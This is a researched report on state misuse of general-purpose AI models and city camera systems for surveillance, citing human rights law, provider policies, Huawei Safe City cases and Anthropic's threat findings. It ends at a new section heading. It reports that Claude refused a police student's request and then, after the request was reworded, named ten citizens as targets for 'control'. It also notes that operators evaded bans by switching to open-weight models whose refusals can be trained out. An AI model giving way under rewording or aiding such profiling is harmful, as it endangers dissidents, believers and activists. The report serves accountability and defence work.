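# Government misuse of general-purpose AI models: where it happens and what can detect or prevent it

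## What state misuse means and where a government can run a model

A general-purpose AI model is trained for many tasks, such as writing, coding and reading images, rather than for surveillance. Examples include Claude, from the US company Anthropic, and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Governments use such models for ordinary office work, but some security agencies and their contractors also use them to watch people, keep files on them and silence them. In a 2026 threat report, Anthropic described surveillance operations it had found on its service between January and July of that year. State-aligned groups, state contractors and commercial spyware vendors had used Claude to build or run the operations, with cases from China, Iran and West Africa.

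Surveillance used to need a large staff, which protected people by limiting how many could be watched. In 2022 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights told the UN Human Rights Council that data analysis software had already removed much of this protection, so that one officer could follow the social media accounts of dozens of people and a small team could profile thousands. General-purpose models reduce the staff needed even further. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups, which once had many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. Anthropic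 could only report cases it saw on its own service, so they don't show how common the practice is.

State misuse is any use of a general-purpose model by a government body, or by a contractor working for one, to monitor, profile or silence people in a way that fails the human rights test for surveillance. The type of regime does not matter. The *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in October 2026, found governments eroding rights with technology in democratic and authoritarian countries alike. A police force in a democracy misuses a model if it runs every protester's posts through it without a legal basis, while a tax office under a dictatorship can answer letters with the same model without misusing it. Propaganda and fake accounts count only when they are part of a campaign against critics. For instance, one operator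 in Anthropic's report monitored journalists of the Uyghur diaspora and also planned mass complaints and bot activity against them.

### The human rights test

The test comes from article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that bars states from interfering with privacy arbitrarily or unlawfully. In *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018), the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) explains what those words require.

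Surveillance needs a basis in law, and that law must be public and precise. It must describe the offences and the categories of people that surveillance may reach. A mere reference to "national security" is too vague, and a secret rule does not count as law. A statute alone is not enough either, because OHCHR treats an interference as unlawful when the law behind it conflicts with the aims of the treaty. Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse* summarises a joint statement in which UN experts warned that broad laws on national security, extremism and cybercrime may themselves contribute to misuse.

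The surveillance must also be necessary for a legitimate aim, such as protecting lives, which rules out tracking political dissenters. It is hard to call a measure necessary if it doesn't work. The High Commissioner's 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council cited evidence that a gunshot detection system in wide police use had wrongly identified sounds as gunshots in 89 per cent of cases, and that many police departments had dropped predictive policing services because they were of limited use.

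Proportionality requires the state to choose the least intrusive option available and to intrude no more than its aim justifies. OHCHR wants surveillance to rest on reasonable suspicion, have a specific target and last no longer than necessary. It considers mass surveillance disproportionate because nobody can assess necessity and proportionality for each person when the state collects everyone's data. Courts have been less absolute. For example, the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), provided strong safeguards apply from start to finish.

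Finally, a body independent of the agency, preferably a court, should authorise the surveillance before it starts, and independent bodies should supervise it while it runs and review it afterwards. OHCHR wants separate institutions to handle authorisation and oversight. Agencies should keep records of every measure, and the people they watched should learn of the surveillance afterwards.

Much of what agencies feed into general-purpose models is already public, such as posts and news articles. According to OHCHR, the right to privacy applies when a government collects and analyses what a person has put on social media, though officials may assume that no privacy right covers public material. Collection alone affects the right, even before any person or algorithm has examined the data.

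These duties are harder to apply to exiles. OHCHR holds that a state owes them to anyone within its power or effective control, including people abroad, and gives the example of a government that taps communications infrastructure in another country. That wording less clearly covers a government that remotely copies an exile's public posts, though the state where the exile lives does have a duty to protect its residents from such interference. The doubt makes little difference to the definition of misuse, since a file on someone for organising a vigil has no legitimate aim wherever that person lives.

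### What the providers forbid

The provider, meaning the company that makes a model and offers access to it, sets limits of its own in a usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a long section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement; the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms. Among other things, customers may not use Claude to:

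- track people without their consent through their location, biometrics, online activities, communications or associations, or build tools for doing so
- unmask anonymous people or compile dossiers in order to harass, surveil or harm them
- pick out content for a government to censor
- make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest.

Police may still use Claude for legal research, and Anthropic also leaves room for aggregated or anonymised analysis.

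OpenAI relies more on prior approval. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require the company's review before any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use. OpenAI also prohibits face recognition databases that include people without their consent, real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and crime prediction based solely on profiling or personal traits.

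Anthropic may change its usual limits for a government customer to suit that customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions to certain rules case by case, but it bans mass domestic surveillance for all customers. That ban does not appear to cover people abroad, whereas OHCHR says protection must not depend on nationality.

The test and the policies can give opposite results. For example, a country may require phone and internet companies to store every subscriber's traffic data. Its intelligence service could then lawfully pull those records and have a model identify the people who attended a rally. OHCHR considers such retention laws to exceed what is necessary and proportionate, so this use would fail the test even though it is lawful in that country.

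Suppose police in an EU country are looking for an abducted child, and a judge authorises live face recognition at one railway station for one afternoon. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* notes that the Act bans real-time biometric identification by police in public places but allows exceptions. A search this narrow could well pass the human rights test. It would still break OpenAI's policy unless the company had granted an exception, and it would break Anthropic's because a warrant does not lift that policy's ban on tracking people without consent. In practice, US law enforcement agencies have felt stifled by Anthropic's limits, according to a Semafor story recounted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

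A provider's policy team can close an account for breaching its terms without deciding whether the use violated human rights law. A regulator or investigator needs the human rights law test, because the provider can rewrite its policy or waive parts of it by contract.

### How to recognise a low-oversight setting

Whether surveillance is proportionate is a matter of judgement, and an outsider rarely has the facts to make it. Whether anyone is in a position to check is easier to establish. A setting has low oversight when these things are missing:

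- A warrant. Does the law require independent authorisation for this kind of data, and does the software demand proof of it before running a search?
- An independent court. Can judges outside the agency's chain of command refuse or stop the surveillance, and have they ever done so?
- A public record of purchase. Is there a tender, a contract notice or a budget line that identifies the system and its supplier?
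- A route of complaint. Do people learn that an agency has watched them, and can some body order the agency to correct or delete the file?

Most of this follows directly from OHCHR's conditions. OHCHR asks states to be open about their surveillance practices. The purchase record is a practical substitute for that openness, and outsiders can look it up.

The rules can differ within one agency. A police force may need a warrant to tap a phone but no authorization to scrape social media. In 2022, the High Commissioner saw few signs that states were moving to regulate social media intelligence, and found that most authorities with biometric surveillance systems kept running them without a legal basis. Agencies can also avoid the procedures for collecting data themselves by buying it from brokers. Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* found that authorities often surveil protests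 in secret, without a clear legal basis or the usual safeguards.

Software may also fail to enforce a legal rule. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records, but the developer of a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service removed the warrant check from the component that writes files on phone users. Where all four safeguards are missing, a company somewhere in the supply chain may be the only outsider that could notice the misuse.

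### The chain from chip to agency

Large models run on specialised chips, and governments can restrict trade in these through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to listed buyers. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wants states to apply such controls to surveillance technology too. Before granting a licence, officials would examine the destination country's laws, the end user's human rights record and the oversight in place there.

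A model is a set of files. The most important part is its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Some providers keep the weights private. Others publish them, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines.

The host is whoever runs the model. With hosted access, the customer sends a request to a model running on machines that belong to the provider or a cloud company, and only the answer comes back. The customer never holds the weights. A cloud company can add its own rules to the provider's. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, Microsoft in 2024 barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI Service for any face recognition, and barred police elsewhere from using it for real-time recognition with mobile cameras. An agency can also host a model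 itself, in which case no outside company is involved in running it.

The application comes after the host. It is the program an officer opens, such as a case-management system or the screens of a camera control room. A vendor may sell it as a finished product, or a contractor may write it to order, and it may contain models from several companies. When the application uses a hosted model, requests reach the provider under the vendor's account, and the provider may not know which agency is behind them. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products built on Claude and to customers who come through cloud companies and resellers. OpenAI requires approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for an application just because it contains one. Police use through such an application would still need OpenAI's approval, though the company might not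 learn of it.

The agency is the last link. It decides whom to look for and what to do with the output.

How much a provider can do about misuse depends mostly on who hosts the model. In a refusal, the model declines a request because of its training or instructions. Trained refusals remain when someone downloads the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Other safeguards work only where the provider or a partner can see the traffic. A classifier is a program that labels a message or an account as likely or unlikely to break a rule, and usage monitoring combines classifiers with human investigators who review how accounts use the model. The provider can use neither when a government runs the model on its own machines.

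### Where a model fits into surveillance

Surveillance has four stages. An agency collects data, for example from cameras, phone networks or social media. It identifies the people in the data by matching faces, phone numbers or account names against databases. It analyses what they do, whom they know and what they believe, sometimes assigning risk scores. Then it acts, for example by monitoring people more closely, questioning or arresting them, or denying them essential services.

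People change their behaviour well before the last stage. In surveys that the High Commissioner cited in 2022, between 34 and 61 per cent of writers, depending on the country, had avoided certain topics or considered doing so for fear of government surveillance. In a Norwegian survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they would avoid words that the police monitor. These surveys cover attitudes and habits, so they do not show how many people stayed away from a particular protest. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes an April 2026 report on such chilling effects by the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association.

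Before general-purpose models, each stage needed its own specialised software and staff. A general-purpose model can serve three roles across these stages.

A model can write the software that a government uses to collect data on people and identify them. Anthropic's report describes an Iranian unit that had Claude help build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested the identities of social media users. Claude never saw a finished file on anyone, but it contributed to both collection and identification.

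A model can do the analyst's work. A linked Iranian unit used Claude for a network analysis of 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In this use, the personal data passes through the model itself, and the output is about particular people.

A model can also run inside the finished system, where it answers officers' queries as one component among many. In the Malian platform, a model on local machines writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Claude helped design and write the software, but a different model runs inside it.

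Safeguards work better against some of these roles than others. In the Iranian cases, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software, probably partly because code for matching two lists of names looks much the same whether it is for a shop or a secret police force. A provider also has more chances to notice misuse by an analyst, who uses the model every day, than by a programmer, who needs it only until the software works.

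### Five deployment contexts

A deployment context is where a model runs, who operates it, and who can see and stop its use. The table groups the ways a state can run a general-purpose model into five deployment contexts. "On-premises" means the model runs on the customer's own machines, where the provider cannot see how it is used. A cloud tenancy is a part of a cloud company's data centre reserved for one customer. A classified network is one that a government keeps separate from the public internet for secret work.

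| Deployment context | Can the provider see the use? | Can the model refuse? | Can the provider withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, which officials or contractors open like any other customer | Yes, requests pass through machines under its control or a partner's | Yes, request by request | Yes, by closing the account, though the user may open another or switch models |
| Systems built with a hosted model and then run on-premises | Only during the building | Only requests for help with the building | Only the help; the finished system keeps running |
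| Open-weight models run on-premises | No | Only until the operator trains the refusals out | No, the operator has the files |
| Vendor-built city systems, such as Huawei's Safe City package of cameras, networks and command centres | The vendor may see some of it through maintenance; the maker of a model inside it usually cannot, unless that model is hosted | Face and number-plate recognition software has no refusals; a general-purpose model inside the system may | The vendor can stop updates and repairs; installed equipment keeps working |
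| Open government contracts, including cloud tenancies and classified networks | Depends on the contract and the network, and least likely on a classified one | Yes, but the contract may loosen the limits | Yes, if the contract allows it, at the risk of a dispute with the government |

A "yes" in the table means only that the provider has the opportunity to act. In one Chinese case on ordinary accounts, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened. Under an open contract, a provider that insists on its limits may be penalized. ConductAtlas recorded that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

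Operators can also move between contexts. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen some of them switch to open-source models once its safeguards or account bans caused too much friction. When a banned operator switches, the provider loses sight of their activity entirely, after having seen more of it than it could in any other context.

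## City camera systems sold to governments: Huawei Safe City and its rivals

Kenya ordered Africa's first Safe City system in 2014 from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and a local mobile network. By 2019 Huawei said it had installed such systems in 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions, though Quartz noted that many of them were in China. The count includes both plain camera systems and those with face recognition, so it doesn't show how many police forces can search for a face.

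The best recent figures, which cover spending rather than the number of cities, come from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. It reported in March 2026 that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on face recognition and car tracking in public spaces. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) lists the largest buyers as Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million). The true total must be higher, because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine. Nyabiage reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies supplied all 11, though firms from South Korea, Israel and the United States also sell such equipment.

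Camera systems are starting to use general-purpose models for video search, but most of what outsiders know about the misuse of city cameras comes from older systems, whose software only matches faces or reads number plates.

### What a contract buys

A Safe City contract gives the police a communications network that includes cameras. In Kenya, according to Domino Theory, Huawei had to build and maintain 116 mobile base stations, 7,000 handheld terminals, 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems. The video goes to a national command centre, which Huawei claims supports more than 9,000 officers and 195 police stations (quoted in Feldstein, 2020, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

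The Kenyan government signed its contract with Safaricom, the country's largest mobile network. Safaricom (2014) announced that it would build the system at its own cost, for KSh14.9 billion before tax, and then hand its operation to the police. The government would use it free for a year and pay in annual instalments from 2016. ITWeb Africa's *True cost of Kenyan surveillance system revealed* put the additional maintenance fee at KSh440 million a year over ten years. This figure emerged after parliament had suspended the project to investigate the tender.

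Ugandan police put the cost of the country's camera system at $126 million. The government paid $16.3 million up front and financed most of the rest with a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank. Two Chinese companies had competed for the contract in a classified bidding process. President Yoweri Museveni said the first phase gave Kampala 83 monitoring centres with 522 operators and 50 commanders. The police also planned to link the camera data with data from other agencies, including the tax authority and the immigration department. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the state has since connected the cameras to its number plate tracking system.

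Zambia often appears on lists of Huawei's Safe City customers, including Feldstein's, but Huawei says it never sold a Safe City system there. *State surveillance and digital rights in Zambia*, a book chapter written by Phiri and Abraham in 2024, reports that the government paid ZTE, another Chinese company, about $210 million with money from Chinese banks. The system includes a national command centre, 36 communication towers, police radio and video surveillance. The party that won power in 2021 had condemned the project while in opposition, but finished it in 2022.

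Chinese loans often determine the supplier. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank, that requires the borrower to buy cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. Such terms leave a procurement officer little room to ask a rival supplier for better safeguards.

Hikvision is the camera maker that most often competes or shares contracts with Huawei in these countries, and the United States has placed trade restrictions on both companies. Hikvision cameras cover Nairobi's central business district. According to the same book's chapter on Kenya, researchers found security flaws that would let hackers control the cameras remotely. CloudWalk, a Chinese face recognition company, has a project in Zimbabwe. Australian researchers wrote that the agreement would send biometric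 data on millions of Zimbabweans to China to improve the company's software. Feldstein thought this might be true but found too few similar cases to call it a trend. Western companies also take part, and Huawei has listed the US firm Johnson Controls and the Australian firm iOmniscient among its Safe City partners.

### What the vendor's staff can reach

Huawei says it has no access to a system after the sale. Adam Lane, a public affairs director at the company, told Quartz that it only sells systems and trains customers. This is hard to reconcile with a maintenance contract, because anyone who repairs a server or updates its software normally needs administrator rights, which usually also give access to the stored footage and the lists of people the police are looking for. How much an engineer sees in practice depends on the contract, which is classified in Uganda, and on whether the police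 supervise and log the work.

Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei technicians had gone beyond repairs and personally helped security officers in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

The Ugandan target was Bobi Wine, a pop star and member of parliament who had become Museveni's main challenger. In December 2018 a six-man police team spent days trying to get into his WhatsApp and Skype messages with spyware supplied by another company, but failed. The officers then asked Huawei technicians working in their offices for help, and the technicians got in within two days using the same spyware. In a WhatsApp group, the team found the names of 11 lawmakers Wine planned to bring on stage at a concert. Police stopped the event and arrested Wine and dozens of his supporters. The unit relied on a 2010 law that lets the government act "to secure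 its multidimensional interests", wording far too vague to be a precise public rule.

In Zambia, Huawei employees helped the government find bloggers who ran a news site critical of President Edgar Lungu. The employees got into the bloggers' Facebook pages, found their phone numbers there, and used another company's spyware to locate the phones. In April 2019, two technicians showed officials the phones' live positions on a map and stayed in contact with the police who went to arrest the bloggers in the north-west of the country. Two Zambian officials said that Huawei employees made up about half of the 40 staff at the data centre where this happened.

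Huawei denied the report that it had helped Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. It said an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. According to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*, a spokesman for Ugandan President Museveni called the report totally false, and Zambia's government spokeswoman called it malicious.

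The *Journal*'s reporters spoke to more than a dozen security officials and saw internal police documents that named the Huawei engineers, as well as screenshots of Wine's chats. Zambia's ruling party had posted on Facebook that police tracked the bloggers with the help of Huawei experts, and its spokesman told the paper that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei to trace people who spread "fake news". Uganda's government confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with its police and intelligence agencies. The presence of Huawei staff inside these units is therefore well established, but the accounts of what they did there come mostly from unnamed officials.

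Parkinson and colleagues found no sign that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the operations, that anyone spied for Beijing, or that any feature of Huawei's equipment made the operations possible. Neither operation involved cameras or face recognition. Feldstein and others have nonetheless used the story to illustrate how Safe Cities lend themselves to abuse. The story supports the narrower point that engineers whom a vendor sends to support a system may end up helping to run operations, but it is not evidence that anyone misused AI vision.

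### How a face search works

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Two pictures of the same person should give similar templates. The software compares the new template with those on a watch list of people the police are looking for, and calculates a similarity score for each pair. It sends an alert if a score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. Raising the threshold makes the software flag fewer strangers but miss more of the people on the list.

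In a hypothetical city, cameras scan 200,000 faces a day, and the software wrongly matches 0.3% of passers-by to someone on a police watchlist, producing 600 false alerts. Ten people on the watchlist also walk past, and the software identifies nine. The police get 609 alerts, of which nine, or about 1.5%, are correct, so they have to check about 68 alerts for every listed person they find.

The result is this poor because few passers-by are on the list. The same software can do far better at a protest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20,000 people attend a rally and 2,000 of them are on a police list of known activists. With the same error rates, the software finds 1,800 activists and wrongly flags 54 other people, so 97% of the alerts are right. Errors are a serious problem for anyone police wrongly stop, but they do little to protect a protest movement whose regular members are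 already on file.

Longer lists also produce more false matches, because each added face is another chance of error. If the error rate is 0.3% for a list of 1,000 people, a single comparison goes wrong about three times in a million. Searching one photograph against 30 million identity card pictures at the same threshold would bring up about 90 wrong people. Police would probably raise the threshold or look only at the top few candidates, and better software makes fewer mistakes, but an officer still has to choose between people who look alike.

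Kenya is planning a search of this kind. In June 2026 its interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced a KSh25 billion system to match camera footage with national identity photographs in six cities. Money254's *New Tech Linking CCTV Footage to National IDs Will Cost Ksh25 Billion* quotes him as saying that police would use the matches for investigations but not as evidence in court, so a judge may never examine a wrong match. He also promised that cameras would watch only public spaces, but that limit would not protect people at a demonstration. Capital FM's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest “Goons”* (2026) links the plan to protests in its headline.

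### Evidence of use against protesters and opponents

The strongest evidence comes from Moscow, whose camera network is not a Huawei Safe City. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures on social media and arrested him in the metro a few days later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that police had used face recognition both to identify him and to find him, and that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The court heard both sides in this case, which has not happened in any of the African cases.

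The best evidence on Huawei's systems comes from Uganda, where the arrest of two presidential candidates in November 2020 set off protests in which more than 50 people died. *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz Africa report preserved in the AI Incident Database, says police confirmed that the Huawei cameras helped them track down some of the more than 836 suspects they arrested. ADF, the US military's Africa Command magazine, gives nearly the same account, probably from the same police statement.

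The police's own admission is strong evidence that they used the cameras after a protest, but only moderate evidence that they used face recognition. Officers could have run a face search, traced number plates or watched the recordings. A face search is plausible because a police spokesman had said the year before, in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*, that face recognition was already part of policing. Whether the police misused the cameras depends on whom they were looking for. Tracing someone who set fire to a car could pass the human rights test, but tracing people for attending the protest could not. No court supervised the searches.

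The remaining evidence is weaker. Local and international rights groups say that Ugandan police have used footage to monitor opposition rallies since 2019, but the published accounts describe no specific case. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* mentions reports that police officers sold personal data from the cameras to criminals, which would be a different kind of abuse. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* says the Institute of Development Studies found that governments often use these systems to monitor opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters. The country findings in IPS's summary are weaker than that claim. In Mozambique, the government put cameras in areas where the opposition is concentrated, which suggests a motive but does not prove that it used them to monitor opponents. In Zimbabwe,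 critics fear that face recognition is used to target them.

Fear of a camera system can discourage protest even if no one uses the system to search for anyone. CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse* describes Belgrade, where Huawei supplied hundreds of cameras that can identify and follow individuals. Serbian officials said the system helped to reduce crime. Some protesters had second thoughts about joining anti-government demonstrations once the cameras appeared. This is decent evidence of a chilling effect, though only from the people the reporters spoke to.

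Kenya provides some evidence in the other direction. When Murkomen announced the new system, he said the country had no database against which police could match faces from cameras. *Kenya to Link National ID Database with CCTV Cameras* (Olage, 2026) adds that investigators still reviewed footage by hand and circulated suspects' pictures to the public. If Murkomen was right, Kenyan police could not have identified protesters by searching national records for their faces during the first 11 years of the Safe City, though they may have used short watch lists or recognised people by eye. An investigator who finds "AI cameras" in a contract should ask what database the cameras are connected to.

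### Searching video by description

Older video software can look only for things its developers listed in advance, such as a red car or a person with a backpack, but models that read both images and text do not have this limit. Developers train such a model on a huge number of captioned pictures until it converts a picture and a fitting caption into similar lists of numbers. The camera system computes and stores a list for each frame, or for each person in it. When an officer types "woman in a green headscarf carrying a banner", the system converts the phrase into a list too and ranks the stored pictures by how similar their lists are to it.

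An officer can search the footage for a party flag, a slogan on a T-shirt or religious dress without having a name or a photograph of a face. A law that regulates only face recognition may not apply to such a search. The search also returns a best match even if the person was never there, so the officer can easily follow up the wrong person.

A model that only produces these lists of numbers cannot refuse a request. Some products instead send selected frames to a chatbot-style model, which describes them or answers questions about them. This model might refuse to pick out worshippers or demonstrators if the vendor has left its refusals in place.

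Police have already bought tools that come close to this. *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (O'Donnell, 2025) describes Track, a product of the US company Veritone that follows people through video by attributes such as body size, hair, clothing and accessories, without using their faces. Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments, and federal prosecutors began using it in 2024. Searching by set attributes is narrower than searching by any phrase an officer can think of, but both avoid the rules on face recognition. Kenya's plan, as the minister described it, is for face matching only.

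Search by description also lets an officer type a question, which takes much less training than analysing the data and requires fewer colleagues to watch the recordings. This weakens one reason for worrying less about Safe Cities. In 2020 Feldstein judged that they were probably not yet a major tool of repression in Africa, because most governments lacked the trained staff to analyse the data and act on it, and preferred blunter methods such as internet shutdowns and arrests, or spyware on particular people's phones. Feldstein also thought that a government needs disciplined security forces and a working chain of command to use what it finds, and software does not supply those.

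### Unrest and the market for face recognition

Governments rarely explain why they buy surveillance systems, but the timing of their purchases can suggest a motive. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest from a database of news reports. Local authorities bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

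The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because weather affects how likely people are to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. In places that had already bought more face recognition, weather that favours protest led to less protest than it did elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues say they cannot estimate the size of the effect precisely. Places that invest in cameras may also become stricter in ways that contracts do not record. Still, this is some of the best evidence that face recognition helps governments prevent protests, and it does not rely only on claims by police or activists.

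The contracts helped the sellers too. Companies that won them produced about 49% more software products in the following two years and became more likely to export.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) counted 201 export deals for face recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by US companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. The paper found no such pattern in their purchases of AI from the United States or of other advanced technology from China.

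This is a correlation, and a government may buy cameras in a bad year because it fears looting as well as the opposition. Feldstein found that democracies such as Ghana and Botswana bought Chinese systems largely for ordinary policing, and chose them because state subsidies made them cheap and the companies marketed them hard. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, calculated that only 29% of Safe City projects worldwide were in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free.

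### The case for the cameras

Police forces usually justify the cameras by citing crime and a shortage of officers. BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) reports the promise that Huawei's system would slash violent crime, and that opposition leaders replied that the police were too corrupt and overburdened to identify criminals from the footage. A spokesman for Uganda's criminal investigations department called police manpower "critically wanting", and cases there depend heavily on witnesses, so recordings would be useful to the police. Kenya bought its system after a series of terrorist attacks, including the 2013 massacre at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi.

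Huawei claimed that crime in the Nairobi region fell by 46% in 2015 because of its Safe City system. It later retracted its claims about Kenya, according to the chapter on Kenya. The national police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi, and crime rose in Mombasa, which got cameras under the same contract. CSIS found that the benefits claimed for Safe Cities were hard to verify and in some cases looked grossly exaggerated. The Institute of Development Studies found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries it studied. These included Zambia and Senegal, which it judged to face no serious threat of either.

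Hardly anyone has published data good enough to test these cameras, so none of this proves that they are useless. Research on ordinary CCTV gives a rough idea of what to expect. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 evaluations, most of them from Britain and the United States, and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The benefit was greatest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime, which the Ugandan police had promised to cut.

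## Security agencies and contractors using commercial chatbots through ordinary accounts

An official can open a chatbot account in minutes, usually without leaving a public record of the purchase, whereas buying a city camera network takes a tender, a loan and years of construction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese police and state security offices, private contractors and a surveillance vendor that used Claude this way, as well as an operator who worked for officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). All of them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

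### From foreign news to an official briefing

A Chinese operation that wrote briefings for government officials shows the basic routine. Its field was "public opinion monitoring", the official term for tracking and managing what people say online. The operator went through the same steps every day:

1. Collect foreign news coverage from Weibo, X, YouTube, Telegram and Facebook.
2. Give Claude the day's articles, usually 15 to 30 and sometimes more, and tell it to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government.
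3. Have Claude score each item for political sensitivity and list the dissidents, activists and minority communities involved as threats to stability.
4. Have it rewrite the material in official vocabulary. "Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities", and "human rights violations" got scare quotes.
5. Get back a finished briefing in the government's format, in some cases with recommendations for a particular ministry or for enforcement that only a state could carry out.

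The operator kept the instructions in a manual with numbered versions and ran most of the process automatically. Claude was doing roughly one analyst's job, a modest saving in labour. If a person needs 15 minutes to read and summarise an article, 30 articles take seven and a half hours. Anthropic saw no novel capability here either, and found the case notable for how routine the work had become. The company has medium confidence that the operator was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body.

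### Police and state security offices

Chinese officials call the suppression of unrest and dissent "stability maintenance". Anthropic found three such operations and linked them to city-level police and state security bodies, but did not say how confident it was in that link.

A city's cyber police unit had automated the most work. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to copy material from web pages, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. The unit also monitored the X account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China.

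A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but after the student reworded the request, it wrote guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for "control". Depending on the person, control meant stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for a coercive "talk", or closely monitoring their movements and communications. It is unclear whether the student was working on a live case or on coursework.

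The third user was a local state security bureau, which had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and civil society groups. Software first collected material from a fixed list of these groups' websites, and Claude then filled in the government's templates. The briefings described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. The bureau wrote a manual on the procedure for other staff, with a ready-made prompt that told Claude to play a state intelligence analyst. The manual is the best evidence in these cases that an institution had adopted the model, since an employee experimenting alone would have little reason to write one.

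The bureau also asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and details of screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the three operations because they resemble scouting a location before sending people there. Organisers often publish such details, so the requests alone do not prove that the bureau planned to send anyone. They are more worrying because the same office was compiling profiles of individual activists.

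### The religious affairs desk

The Chinese religious affairs unit that had shrunk to a single office used Claude to compile files on Catholics, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians. Its targets included senior cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan and members of the Tibetan administration in exile. It also compiled files on private citizens, such as an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

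Each file followed a template with sections for the target's China-related activities, scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning anything the state could use as leverage over the person. The operator collected birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and social media names, as well as floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages. The operator told it to write from "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult".

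Anthropic believes the accounts belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government, mainly because the targets match the priorities of the party and state bodies that manage religion. One user also told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The user probably didn't invent this role to make Claude more helpful, as people often do, because it was unlikely to have that effect.

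The company does not explain how it learned the unit's former size, but the reported output of thousands of investigations a month allows a rough estimate of the labour involved. An office producing 3,000 a month would complete about 136 per working day. If each took an analyst half a day by hand, the work would need 68 analysts. If one person now reviews them all in an eight-hour day, each file gets about three and a half minutes. That is too little time to check a rumoured scandal against its source, so Claude's mistakes could easily remain in the files.

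### Recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria

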